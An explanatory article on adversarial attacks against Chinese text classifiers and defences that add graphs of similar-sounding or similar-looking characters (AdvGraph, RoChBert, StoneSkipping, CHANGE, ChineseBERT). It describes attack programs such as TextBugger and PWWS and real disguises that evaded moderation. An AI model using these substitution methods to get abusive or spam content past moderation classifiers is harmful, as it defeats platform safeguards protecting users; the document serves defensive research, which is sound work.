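# Defending text classifiers against adversarial inputs by adding external knowledge to the input representation

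## How altered text misleads a classifier, and what knowledge could help

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as spam or ordinary messages, abusive or acceptable comments, and favourable or unfavourable reviews. Online platforms use them to filter far more posts than human moderators could read, which gives some users a reason to write posts that people understand but the classifier gets wrong. An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that a classifier assigns it the wrong label while a human still reads the original meaning. This is usually done by replacing characters or words with variants, which sound, look or mean nearly the same as the originals.

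*RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a Chinese example in which a message about gambling (博彩, *bócǎi*) instead contains the word for spinach (菠菜, *bōcài*), which differs in sound only by its tones. A Chinese reader makes the connection at once, though the written characters don't state it. *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021) calls associations that the reader has to supply "connotative", a term that does not refer to emotional tone here. The paper uses "adversarial knowledge" to mean information, gathered in advance, about which characters or words can replace which others. Some defences give the classifier this information from a source outside the text.

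### From characters to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to replace each character or word with a list of numbers, known as a vector or embedding. The program keeps a table with one row for every item in its vocabulary and looks the rows up. A text of N characters becomes N vectors. The network then combines these into a semantic representation, the vectors by which the model encodes the meaning of the text. A last layer computes one score z for each category, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

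p(category k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)), for C categories.

The category with the highest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

Designs differ mostly in the middle step. Convolutional networks (CNNs) pick out informative short runs of words, while LSTMs process the text in order and keep a running summary. Developers pretrain BERT, a language model from 2018, and its many successors on large amounts of unlabelled text, largely by making them predict hidden words, and then fine-tune them on labelled examples of the task. In *CLUE*, a set of nine Chinese language tasks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe the common arrangement, in which the pretrained model encodes a sentence and a small added layer maps the pooled result to a label. Like the other designs, BERT starts with vectors from a table, which it then adjusts to the surrounding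 words.

Training fills that table by giving similar vectors to characters that appear in similar contexts, which works very well for ordinary writing. But the vectors don't take sound or shape into account, so a variant can go wrong in several ways. A string outside the vocabulary has no row. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that a dictionary holds far fewer words than the 26ⁿ possible strings of n letters, so a deliberate misspelling easily falls outside it. The model then maps the misspelling to a single "unknown" vector that carries nothing of the original word. A rare character does have a row, but training seldom adjusted it. A common word such as 菠菜 has a well-trained vector, but that vector places it among the vegetables. This last case is especially awkward because nothing looks missing. The surrounding words may still reveal the intended meaning, and a model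 like BERT can use them, but the attack results below show that this is not enough to rely on.

### Attacks, and what the attacker can reach

Two attack programs, TextBugger and PWWS, recur throughout the research on these defences. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS. Both programs estimate which words most influence the classifier's output, try variants of those words, and keep the variants that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. TextBugger uses misspellings and near-synonyms, and PWWS uses synonyms. Zhang and colleagues adapted both to Chinese by using characters that sound or look similar instead.

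Neither program needs access to the classifier's internals. A black-box attack uses only the outputs, typically the label and confidence score that a customer of a commercial service receives. A white-box attack also uses the model's parameters. TextBugger has a version for each. Most of the Chinese work assumes a black-box attacker who can send queries.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence, runs the attack against the defended system, and adjusts to it. If the defence is a filter in front of the classifier, the attacker queries the two together and looks for variants that get past both. A defence can do well on a fixed set of altered texts and badly against an adaptive attack, so results from the two kinds of test are not interchangeable.

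Undefended classifiers do poorly on altered text. On English film reviews, Ren and colleagues cut a word-based CNN's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing under 4% of the words. Li and colleagues ran TextBugger against Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, and fooled it on 60.1% of texts while changing about one word in eighteen. They tested Perspective as it was in 2018, so the result is little guide to how the service performs today.

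### Measuring the damage

Three numbers describe how a classifier does. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered texts that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of texts, correctly classified at first, that an attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right once the attacker has finished. Texts that were wrong from the start stay wrong, so

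accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A defence can lower an attack's success rate and still reduce accuracy under attack if it also lowers clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly, and an attack with a 50% success rate overturns 45 of those. The other 45 remain correct, so accuracy under attack is 45%. If a defence cuts the success rate to 40% but lowers clean accuracy to 70%, only 42 texts remain correct. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports a clean accuracy of 94.57% for BERT on English news and a success rate of 64.95% for PWWS, which gives an accuracy under attack of about 33%.

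An attack's success rate also depends on how much of the text the attacker may change. Zhang and colleagues therefore report one rate with no limit and one with changes capped at 20% of the text. When they replaced randomly chosen words in Chinese news articles, attacks on an undefended BERT succeeded 80.59% of the time without the limit and 2.56% with it. The successful unlimited attacks altered 61% of the characters on average, so readers probably would not recognize the original articles. To test their defence AdvGraph, Li and colleagues allowed at most four replacements in texts with an average length of about 40.

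An adversarial text must, by definition, keep its meaning for human readers, but attack programs cannot check this, and studies disagree on whether altered texts meet the requirement. In the TextBugger study, Li and colleagues asked 297 paid raters to label texts as positive or negative, or as toxic or not. The raters gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. Hauser and colleagues instead asked raters whether individual replacements made by four attack methods, including PWWS, preserved the meaning, and estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not.

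The two studies set different standards. A film review can remain plainly hostile after one of its adjectives has changed meaning, so raters who judge the whole text will accept it. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. In the attack their raters scored highest, 24% of replacements were valid in context, so two independent replacements would both be valid about 6% of the time. This test is severe for a task where only the label matters, but it gives good reason to distrust very high success rates for synonym attacks. It does not apply directly to swaps based on sound or shape, where the reader recovers the original word.

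### Why Chinese is the main test case

Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, but about 3,500 common ones account for some 99.5% of running text. A model trained on ordinary writing therefore has very few examples from which to learn vectors for the rest, and an attacker can choose variants from any of them.

Suitable variants are also easy to find. Standard Chinese has few distinct syllables, and one large dictionary lists 149 characters for the syllable *yì* alone. Most characters combine a component that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the sound, so characters that share a component often look and sound alike. For example, 微 and 薇, another pair from *RoChBert*, are both pronounced *wei*, and the second contains almost all of the first.

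Li and colleagues describe two further difficulties. The first is that written Chinese has no spaces between words and each character has its own meaning, which shifts with its neighbours, so replacing one character can change how the surrounding text is interpreted. The second is that attackers change their disguises as platforms learn to catch them. In the paper's collection of real posts, 智樟, written for 智障 ("idiot"), got past a commercial moderation system. The nearest English equivalent is writing a zero for the letter o, but attackers writing in English rely more on typing errors and synonyms.

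### Kinds of external knowledge

Sound is the simplest kind of knowledge to record. Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Chinese pronunciation, represents a character's sound as a short string that a program can compare with others. Shape takes more work to record. A character's written form, or glyph, can be stored as an image, a list of components or a sequence of strokes, and the choice affects which pairs of characters count as similar. Both kinds of knowledge hold in every sentence. For example, 微 and 薇 sound the same whatever the text is about. A developer can therefore compile this knowledge once, before any attack.

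Synonymy is less dependable because two words may be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large English lexical database. In a study by Hauser and colleagues, raters scored PWWS's replacements 3.83 out of 7 when they saw each word pair alone and 2.70 when they saw it in context. A defence that treats every listed synonym as a variant would make the same mistakes.

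Lists of abusive words add a different kind of knowledge by identifying the words that matter for one task, so they are of no use for sorting news. An exact-match list also misses any variant it doesn't contain, unless the developer combines it with knowledge of sound or shape that links the variant 智樟 to the insult 智障.

General knowledge bases record facts about people, places and things, often as a knowledge graph, a network whose links are relations such as "capital of". The models Xu and colleagues test include ERNIE, which extends BERT with more training data and with knowledge from such graphs. These facts help a program interpret a name it has already identified, but a variant makes the name harder to identify in the first place. There is therefore little reason to expect much protection from a general knowledge base unless it also records variants, such as gamblers' use of "spinach".

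### The usual alternatives

Developers had two standard remedies before anyone added knowledge of variants to the input, and both are still the baselines that a new defence has to beat. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) found that most published defences use some form of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels. Developers can do this without knowing why the altered texts mislead the classifier, but they need a supply of such texts, and a black-box attack may take a very large number of queries to produce one. The training also covers only the attacks that the developer thought to include, and real attackers do not usually publish their methods, as Li and colleagues observe in the TextBugger study.

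Spelling correction uses a separate program to find errors in the text and replace them with the likely intended wording before passing it to an unchanged classifier. This defense depends on the corrector, which may miss a variant or change a word that was right. Correction is harder in Chinese because a character typed from a standard keyboard is always a valid character and can only be wrong in context. To propose the right replacement, a Chinese corrector needs information about which characters sound or look alike, so some correctors already use external knowledge.

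The survey also describes methods that certify robustness, which means proving that no permitted change to the text can alter the label. According to Hauser and colleagues, these methods did not scale to large models and datasets as of 2021.

### The Chinese test sets

Six collections of text supply most of the measurements:

- DMSC: short comments on films from the website Douban, positive or negative. The full set runs to millions; Zhang and colleagues used 20,000.
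- SpamAds: 100,000 user comments from the shopping platform Taobao, half of them spam advertisements.
- ChnSentiCorp: 12,000 product and hotel reviews, positive or negative, about 108 characters long on average.
- THUCNews: news articles in fourteen categories, of which Zhang and colleagues used five. At about 189 characters on average, the texts are the longest in their tests.
- OCNLI: about 56,000 sentence pairs, which Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) published in *OCNLI*. The classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
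- TNEWS: 73,360 news headlines in fifteen categories.

Accuracy scores on different datasets are not comparable. On TNEWS, Xu and colleagues measured 71% for humans and just under 60% for the best model of 2020, so a clean accuracy of 57% is unremarkable there. The same score on THUCNews would mean that something was wrong.

### Where to put the knowledge, and what is in dispute

Researchers have used knowledge of variants in three places. Some turn it into vectors and combine these with the semantic representation just before classification, a step known as fusion. AdvGraph takes this approach. Others add information about sound and shape to the language model during pretraining, so that every classifier built on the model starts with it. Still others leave the classifier unchanged and use the knowledge to rewrite the text into standard form before classification.

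Supporters of these methods disagree on five points. The first is how much the methods hurt performance on ordinary text, which makes up most of what a deployed classifier handles. The second is whether developers can prepare the knowledge once and reuse it across tasks without retraining. The third is how much of any improvement comes from the knowledge itself, since it is usually added together with extra training data or a larger network. The fourth is how well each method resists an attacker who knows about it. The fifth is whether large language models, which are trained on far more text than BERT, still need the added knowledge.

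## Adding a graph of similar characters beside the input

To add knowledge of variants by fusion, a developer records which characters sound or look alike, turns that record into one extra vector per character, and feeds the classifier these vectors along with the ordinary ones. Li and colleagues did this for small neural networks in 2021 with AdvGraph, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to BERT in 2022 as RoChBert. Both store the knowledge in an adversarial graph, whose nodes are characters and whose edges join characters that can be variants of each other.

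### The case for a separate component

A character's sound and shape don't depend on a text's topic, so a developer can attach the same graph to any Chinese classifier. Building the same knowledge into a language model requires pretraining every new model with it, and adversarial training requires attacking each classifier separately.

A separate component also leaves the original text in place. If a spelling corrector wrongly changes 樟 in a comment about camphor trees, the classifier never receives the right character. A misleading edge in a graph does less harm, because the ordinary vector for 樟 still reaches the classifier. Developers can also list the edges and delete the bad ones, which they can't do with knowledge spread across a language model's parameters.

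The graph can also cover variants that appear nowhere in the training data. Jiang, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (2019), two years before AdvGraph. They trained spam detectors on texts that contained only original characters and kept all the variants for the test set. On 37,299 product reviews, a small CNN classified 69.3% correctly with ordinary vectors and 79.2% with vectors from a graph of similar characters. On text messages, accuracy rose less, from 80.7% to 83.5%.

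### Edges for sound and shape

AdvGraph's edges have no direction, because if 樟 can replace 障, then 障 can also replace 樟. To link characters that sound alike, Li and colleagues convert each character to pinyin and join two characters if the edit distance between their spellings is 0 or 1. Edit distance normally counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, but this rule allows only deletions. It therefore joins characters spelt *zhang* to each other and to characters spelt *zang* or *zhan*. The paper doesn't mention tones, but the rule presumably ignores them, because counting them would separate 障 (fourth tone) from 樟 (first tone).

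The rule only roughly matches what people hear. Many speakers pronounce *zh* like *z* or confuse *n* with *ng* at the end of a syllable, and in both cases a single deletion turns one spelling into the other. Many also confuse *n* with *l* at the start, but turning *nan* into *lan* takes a substitution, so the rule misses that pair. It also joins *bai* to *bi*, which sound quite different.

Shape has no standard spelling to compare, so Li and colleagues draw each character as an image of 24 × 24 pixels and pass it to a small convolutional network, which outputs a vector h. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, had already used a network of this type. For AdvGraph they trained it on 10,000 hand-labelled triplets drawn from 3,000 common characters. Each triplet contains a character x, a character x⁺ that looks similar and a character x⁻ that does not. Training minimises the triplet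 loss, summed over all triplets:

L = Σ max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖² + α).

The first term is the squared distance from x to the similar character, the second is the squared distance to the dissimilar one, and α is a margin that the developer chooses. For example, if α is 0.2 and the squared distances are 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training moves the similar character closer and the dissimilar one further away. Once the squared distances reach 0.2 and 0.5, the expression inside the brackets is negative, so the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

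The loss comes from *FaceNet* (2015), a face recognition system in which the similar pair is two photographs of one person. *FaceNet* stresses that training needs hard triplets, because most randomly chosen ones already satisfy the margin and the network learns nothing from them. The same applies to characters. A network can easily learn that 障 looks more like 樟 than like 一, but replacing 一 with 陪, which has the same left-hand component as 障, makes the comparison much harder. Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose the dissimilar characters, so it is difficult to judge how fine a distinction their network learned.

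After training, the program links each character to the ten others whose vectors are nearest to its own. Ten is arbitrary, so a very distinctive character still gets ten neighbours, while a character with thirty close lookalikes is linked to only ten of them, plus any others that have it among their own ten nearest.

### From edges to vectors

AdvGraph converts the edges into vectors with a method that Grover and Leskovec introduced in *node2vec* (2016). They adapted it from Skip-gram, an older method that learns a word's vector by using the word to predict others nearby. A graph has no word order, so node2vec produces sequences by walking at random along the edges and treats each walk like a sentence. The nodes that appear near u on these walks make up its neighbourhood, N(u). Training then looks for vectors f that maximise

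Σ_u Σ_{n in N(u)} log p(n | u), where p(n | u) = exp(f(n)·f(u)) / Σ_v exp(f(v)·f(u)).

The dot product f(n)·f(u) is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so raising p(n | u) brings the vectors of neighbours together. The denominator sums over every node in the graph, and keeping it small pushes the vectors of unrelated nodes apart. Computing the whole sum each time would be slow, so the program estimates it from a few randomly chosen nodes, a shortcut called negative sampling.

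Two settings, p and q, control where the walks go. If a walk has just moved from t to v, the program gives each possible next node x a weight:

- 1/p if x is t, so that the walk turns back;
- 1 if x is also a neighbour of t;
- 1/q if x is two steps away from t.

If the edges have weights, the program multiplies by those too. Suppose a walk has gone from 障 to 樟, and that 樟 has only three neighbours: 障, 章 (which sounds like both) and 梓 (which looks like 樟 but has no edge to 障). With p = 2 and q = 0.5, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 2. The walk therefore has a 14% chance of returning to 障, a 29% chance of moving to 章 and a 57% chance of moving outward to 梓. A higher q would keep it closer to 障.

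These settings affect which nodes get similar vectors. Grover and Leskovec tried the method on a network of the 77 people in *Les Misérables*, with edges between those who appear together. It grouped people from the same subplot when q was 0.5, and people with similar positions in the network, such as those who connect different subplots, when q was 2.

A defence needs groups whose members are closely connected, because it has to relate a variant to the character it replaces. Grouping by position in the graph could give two unrelated characters similar vectors simply because both have many variants. Li and colleagues say they use both sampling styles because characters with similar positions may vary in similar ways, but they don't report their values for p and q. Grover and Leskovec chose these values separately for each task, using a tenth of its labelled data. A developer who wants to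 use the same table of vectors for every task has to fix p and q in advance.

### Combining the graph with the text

AdvGraph looks up two vectors for each character, one from node2vec and one from an ordinary embedding table. Two separate networks, called encoders, each reduce one of the resulting sequences to a single vector. The graph encoder produces E_g, and the other encoder produces the semantic representation E_s. AdvGraph joins these two vectors end to end, written E_g ⊕ E_s, and a final layer computes a score F_k(E_g ⊕ E_s) for each category k. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

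Li and colleagues built versions with a CNN and with a bidirectional LSTM. They trained the ordinary vectors from scratch with Skip-gram instead of taking them from BERT, so that any improvement would be easier to attribute to the graph.

An attacker might disguise the insult 智障 ("idiot") as 智樟. 樟 means "camphor tree", so its ordinary vector probably lies near those of other trees, if training adjusted it much. The substitution therefore changes E_s, which may no longer indicate abuse. In the graph, a sound edge joins 障 and 樟 because both are spelt *zhang*, and there may well be a shape edge too because they share the right-hand component 章. Random walks often pass between them and through their many common neighbours, so node2vec gives them similar vectors. The graph encoder therefore receives nearly the same input as it would for 智障, and E_g barely changes.

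If the final layer is linear, its score is the sum of one contribution from each side. Suppose that for the original insult the semantic side contributes 2 in favour of "abusive" and the graph side contributes 1.5. The total of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of 97%. After the substitution, the semantic contribution falls to −1, but the graph contribution falls only to 1.4. The total is then 0.4, or a probability of 60%, so the classifier still labels the comment abusive. With the semantic side alone, the probability would be 27% and the classifier would miss the insult.

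障, 樟, 章 and the surname 张 are all neighbours in the graph, so their graph vectors are too similar to show which *zhang* the writer meant. The encoder has to rely on the surrounding characters, and after 智 the insult 智障 is by far the most likely reading. In 樟树 ("camphor tree"), the graph vector for 樟 is just as close to that of 障, but the next character and the ordinary vector for 樟 both indicate a tree.

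A weakness of this design is that training on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that the final layer will give the graph side enough weight. When a text contains no variants, both sides carry much the same information, so a layer that ignored E_g could do equally well. Li and colleagues don't describe training on altered texts, although the real spam in their data may already have contained some variants.

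### Variants with no direct edge

Spammers who want readers to contact them on WeChat (微信) often disguise its first character, 微, and one common replacement is 崴. Li and colleagues call this a "secondary variation" because their graph has no edge between the two characters. The more familiar reading of 崴 is *wǎi*, and turning *wei* into *wai* takes a substitution, which the sound rule doesn't allow. If the program had used the rarer reading, *wēi*, the graph would have had a direct edge. The result therefore depends partly on how the program handles characters with more than one pronunciation.

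node2vec can still bring 微 and 崴 together if walks pass from one to the other through characters in between. The paper doesn't name these, but 威 is a likely candidate, since it sounds the same as 微 and makes up most of 崴. A walk that goes 微, 威, 崴 places all three in the same neighbourhood, so training pulls their vectors together. A simple list of substitutions would miss the pair unless someone had added it.

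The same process also produces false matches. 威 looks rather like 咸 ("salty"), so a walk can go from 微 through 威 to 咸, which neither sounds nor looks like 微. The number of reachable characters also grows quickly with each step. In RoChBert's larger graph the average character has about 28 neighbours, so two steps could lead to more than 700 characters, about a tenth of the graph, though many of those routes overlap. Characters connected by several routes get closer vectors than those connected by one, but the vectors still can't separate every plausible substitute from every accidental connection.

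### What RoChBert changed in the graph

In RoChBert, Zhang and colleagues, including AdvGraph's lead author Jinfeng Li, set out to fix two problems they see in the earlier graph. First, AdvGraph covers only 3,000 common characters, although attackers can also use rare ones. Second, its image network gives too much weight to layout. It rates 微 as similar to 徵, since both have a left, a middle and a right part, but as dissimilar to 薇, which is 微 with a grass component on top. Adding that component squeezes and shifts everything below it, so the two images match poorly pixel by pixel.

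Stroke codes avoid this problem. Each type of pen stroke has a number, and the code lists a character's strokes in writing order, so a component keeps the same code wherever it sits. Jiang and colleagues list 4525111234 for 课 ("course") and 4523425111234 for 裸 ("naked"). The longest run of digits they share is 25111234, the code for 果, which is the right-hand component of both characters. For 微 and 薇, the longest shared run is the code for all thirteen strokes of 微.

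To build the new graph, Zhang and colleagues took candidate pairs from AdvGraph, StoneSkipping and Argot, a program that generates altered Chinese texts. They scored each pair on the longest run of strokes the two characters shared and on the distance between their vectors from the image network, then kept the pairs whose scores passed a threshold. The threshold also replaced the fixed quota of ten lookalikes per character.

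The resulting graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 edges. Most of the edges, 81,108, record a similarity in shape, and 32,894 record a similarity in sound. The two counts add up to 4,296 more than the total, so 4,296 pairs of characters must be similar in both.

RoChBert's graph has surprisingly few sound edges. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tones. Even if 7,707 characters were spread evenly over them, about 70,000 pairs would share a syllable, and an uneven spread would give more. RoChBert's graph must therefore leave out over half of the pairs that AdvGraph's sound rule would join. This reduces accidental matches but makes the method rely more on indirect connections.

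For StoneSkipping, Jiang and colleagues built a much larger graph, with 25,949 characters and 7,705,051 relations. Three quarters of the relations come from Zhengma, a typing code based on a character's components. They weighted each edge by similarity, so a walk is more likely to follow a close match. To limit the noise from so many edges, they modified node2vec to learn 500 "variation families", groups of characters that tend to occur on the same walks, and to add information about these groups to each character's vector.

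### Joining the graph to BERT

Zhang and colleagues object that AdvGraph's two sides barely interact, because it only concatenates the finished vectors. With a linear final layer, for instance, the graph side makes the same contribution whatever the semantic side contains. The classifier can't learn to rely more on the graph when the wording looks odd. RoChBert uses transformer layers instead, in which the vector at each position becomes a weighted combination of the vectors at all positions, with weights that depend on the text. It works as follows:

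1. BERT converts a text of l characters into l vectors, which already take the surrounding words into account.
2. A separate table supplies each character's node vector, and a transformer layer processes the resulting sequence.
3. The program joins these processed vectors end to end, and a linear layer compresses them into one vector that summarises the sound and shape of the whole text.
4. The program copies this summary to all l positions and concatenates it with BERT's vector at each one.
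5. A second transformer layer mixes the two kinds of information, and a classifier assigns the label.

Letters, digits, punctuation and some characters have no node in the graph, so matching node vectors directly to BERT's vectors would leave some positions without a node vector. The summary in step 3 avoids this problem. But the position of 樟 then receives a summary of the whole sentence instead of the node vector for 樟, and the second transformer layer has to extract the information relevant to that position.

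RoChBert keeps the node vectors frozen, so training on a task can't change them. Zhang and colleagues do this to keep information about sound and shape separate from meaning. If the vectors weren't frozen, training on abusive comments would adjust the vector for 障 often and the vector for 樟 hardly ever, making the two less similar. The classifier would then lose the connection that the graph was meant to provide.

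To make the classifier use the graph, RoChBert also trains on altered texts. During an attack, the classifier may still give the right label after the first few replacements, though with falling confidence. Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the final text, which fools the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also keep the intermediate texts if the attack succeeds and changes no more than a set share of the text (30% or 45% in most of their tests). They stop collecting altered texts once these outnumber the original training set, then add the originals.

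This yields several training texts from each attack. On the ChnSentiCorp reviews, TextBugger had to be run on only 1,653 of the 9,600 training texts, producing about six altered texts from each, while ordinary adversarial training ran it on all 9,600. But a developer must still generate new altered texts for each classifier, so RoChBert is less convenient than a component that anyone can prepare once and plug in.

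In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, fusion with transformer layers instead of plain concatenation made unlimited attacks much less successful, but it made attacks capped at 20% of the text more successful.

### Other ways to join them

Jiang and colleagues had already tried something between concatenation and a transformer. StoneSkipping combines a character's text vector T and graph vector G through a gate:

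P = σ(W[G, T] + b), N = P ⊙ T + (1 − P) ⊙ G.

The function σ turns each number in P into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Where P is near 1, the combined vector N comes mostly from the text, and where P is near 0, N comes mostly from the graph. The model learns W and b during training. Because T and G are fixed for each character, the gate mixes them in the same proportions in every sentence. For example, it can't favour the graph for 樟 after 智 and the text for 樟 before 树. A bidirectional language model then processes the combined vectors and takes context into account.

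Their accuracy scores allow a comparison of several designs, all with the same CNN as the classifier:

| Input to the classifier | Text messages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Text vectors only (Skip-gram) | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| Output of a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 68.8% |
| Graph vectors only (node2vec) | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Graph vectors only (StoneSkipping) | 83.9% | 81.2% |
| StoneSkipping graph and text vectors, concatenated | 84.9% | 81.1% |
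| Full StoneSkipping | 85.1% | 85.4% |

Concatenation raised the score by a point on the text messages and didn't raise it on the reviews, which supports Zhang and colleagues' complaint. The full system scored 4.3 points higher than concatenation on the reviews, but it has both the gate and the language model, so we can't tell from the scores which of them helped. Jiang and colleagues give an example of why both kinds of vector are useful. A graph-only classifier caught a refund scam, written with 薇 for 微 and 江 for 红, that a text-only classifier missed. But it missed a plainly worded insult that the text-only classifier caught.

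*Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent defence, CHANGE, which adds possible original characters from the graph to the text. A language model first estimates how probable each character is in its context, and the program treats the least probable ones as suspect. It looks up each suspect character in the graph and appends the possible originals to the end of the text, with markers for the type of similarity. An attention mask, which limits the positions each vector can draw information from, connects each appended character only to the suspect character it might replace, so that wrong candidates don't affect the rest of the sentence directly.

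CHANGE lets BERT weigh specific candidates in context, whereas AdvGraph provides only a vector that resembles all of them. But CHANGE consults the graph only after detecting a suspicious character, so it can miss a variant that looks plausible. AdvGraph and RoChBert avoid this problem by looking up every character. CHANGE also follows only single edges, so it would miss 崴 as a substitute for 微 unless the graph listed that pair.

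Xiong and colleagues found that the graph needed further pretraining to give its full benefit. They tested a Chinese BERT on fixed sets of altered TNEWS headlines, using macro-F1, which weights every category equally. On headlines altered by Argot, the undefended model scored 49.63. Adding the graph during fine-tuning raised this to 50.94, about 40% of the total improvement. The score rose to 52.87 with further pretraining on about 13 GB of text, in which the model was trained to detect altered characters and predict hidden parts of the graph's suggestions. When they made the altered headlines from the defence's own graph instead, the total gain was almost the same, at 3.23 points against 3.24, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the attacker using the same list of variants.

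### Running cost and updates

Li and colleagues describe AdvGraph as lightweight, with "sub-linear computational complexity", but they report no timings and don't say what the complexity is sub-linear in. It can't be sub-linear in the length of the text, because the program has to look up and process a vector for every character. The claim makes sense for the size of the graph, since looking up a vector takes about the same time in a table of 3,000 characters as in one of 30,000.

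The graph itself should take little computation to build. Grover and Leskovec report that node2vec handles networks with millions of nodes in a few hours, and character graphs have only thousands. With their usual settings of ten walks per node and eighty steps per walk, RoChBert's graph needs about six million steps. At 128 numbers per character, its vectors would take about 4 megabytes. The second encoder adds more computation because it runs on every message. It could roughly double the work of a small CNN but would add proportionally less to BERT. Zhang and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of training texts they had to attack and don't report running times.

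Updating the graph takes more work than adding an edge. node2vec's objective depends only on dot products, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together, so two runs can produce equally good vectors with completely different coordinates. A classifier trained on the old vectors wouldn't work with the new ones. The developer would have to retrain it or keep the old vectors fixed while fitting vectors for the new characters. Retraining a small classifier takes much less computation than pretraining a language model, but attackers change their disguises often enough for the extra work to matter.

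### Disguises that don't replace one character with another

An edge in AdvGraph or RoChBert joins one character to one other, but some disguises replace one character with several. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle visually disguised Chinese, includes characters split into their parts, such as 力口 for 加 ("add"). It also replaces the parts with lookalikes from other scripts, such as the Japanese katakana カロ for 加. Its creators checked each disguise by eye and kept it only if the original character was recoverable.

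A character-by-character lookup treats 力口 as "strength" followed by "mouth", and the katakana have no nodes in the graph. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RoChBert doesn't cover split characters or inserted symbols, but argue that there are few such disguises and that simple rules can filter them out. That is plausible for 力口 alone, but less convincing once attackers can use lookalikes from several scripts, because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each component.

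Graphs can include some of these cases. Xiong and colleagues' graph also links characters to their pinyin spellings to cover writers who type *wei* instead of 微. A developer could similarly link 力口 to 加, but the program would then have to determine, before any lookup, whether two neighbouring characters are separate or the two halves of a single character.

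## Teaching a language model sound and shape during pretraining

AdvGraph and RoChBert learn to use their graphs only from the labelled texts of a single task. The ChnSentiCorp training texts contain about a million characters in all, and many rare characters never appear in them. Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) argue in *RoCBert* that a model can hardly learn to handle every kind of altered text from so few examples. They therefore teach it about sound and shape during pretraining, on billions of characters of unlabelled text.

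Adding sound and shape during pretraining has other advantages. If the information enters near the bottom of a deep network, all the layers above can process a character's sound and shape together with the rest of the sentence. A developer can also fine-tune the pretrained model on ordinary labelled texts, without attacking each new classifier to collect altered ones. And the model only has to give the altered text nearly the same vector as the original, whereas a spelling corrector has to recover the exact original wording.

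### Pictures of letters

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model very little about what characters look like. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* with ELMo, a 2018 language model that builds each word's vector from vectors for its characters. After ELMo was trained on a billion words of English, the vectors closest to that of A mostly belonged to unrelated Chinese characters, presumably because training had hardly adjusted those vectors. For a second version of ELMo, the researchers drew each character as a 24 × 24 pixel image and used the 576 pixel values as its vector, which they kept fixed during training.

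They then replaced letters at random with other forms of the same letter, such as accented ones. Six people restored at least 93% of the characters even with 80% of them altered, but three programs for labelling parts of speech all fell below 60% of their normal scores with only 40% altered.

Without adversarial training, the image vectors helped considerably with converting spelling into pronunciation but slightly lowered the scores for labelling parts of speech and phrases. When half the characters were altered, adversarial training alone raised the part-of-speech score by about 12 points, and combining it with the image vectors raised the score by about 20. Eger and colleagues suspect that ELMo's later layers dampened the effect of the image vectors. It seems that a model can have information about shape but make little use of it unless its training includes altered text.

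Raw pixels are also a crude measure of visual similarity. Eger and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors rate capital and lowercase *s* as dissimilar because the comparison depends on size. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) reports that many of the characters nearest to Q by this measure don't look like Q to a person.

Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020), in *Word Shape Matters*, compressed images of letters into shorter vectors and tested them on an artificial task. They invented 30 three-letter words, half positive and half negative, and labelled each three-word sentence according to the majority of its words. On sentences with added noise, a classifier given only each letter's identity scored 83.45%, while one given the image vectors scored over 99.7% in all four fonts. But the noise consisted of random letters, so the image-based classifier can't have succeeded by recognising lookalikes.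 The compact vectors may have made it less sensitive to unfamiliar sequences.

Wang and colleagues' test on French-to-English translation is closer to real use. Image vectors raised the score on text with common misspellings from 28.86 to 33.09 and barely changed the score on clean text. When combined with adversarial training, image vectors helped with some kinds of training noise and hurt with others. Models with image vectors also needed more passes through the data.

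### ChineseBERT

Information about shape and sound is especially useful to a language model in Chinese, even when nobody is attacking it. The characters for "river", "lake" and "liquid" share a component that means water. About 700 of the 7,000 common characters have more than one pronunciation, often with different meanings. For example, 乐 means "music" when read *yuè* and "happy" when read *lè*. *ChineseBERT* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) added both kinds of information to a BERT-style model to improve its understanding of ordinary text rather than to resist attacks.

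ChineseBERT starts with three vectors of equal length for each character. One comes from an ordinary embedding table. For the glyph vector, the program draws the character in three fonts at 24 × 24 pixels and passes all the pixel values through a single layer. For the pinyin vector, another program chooses the pronunciation that fits the context, then a small convolutional network processes its letters and tone. The three vectors are joined, and a further layer reduces the result to the length of one vector before it enters BERT.

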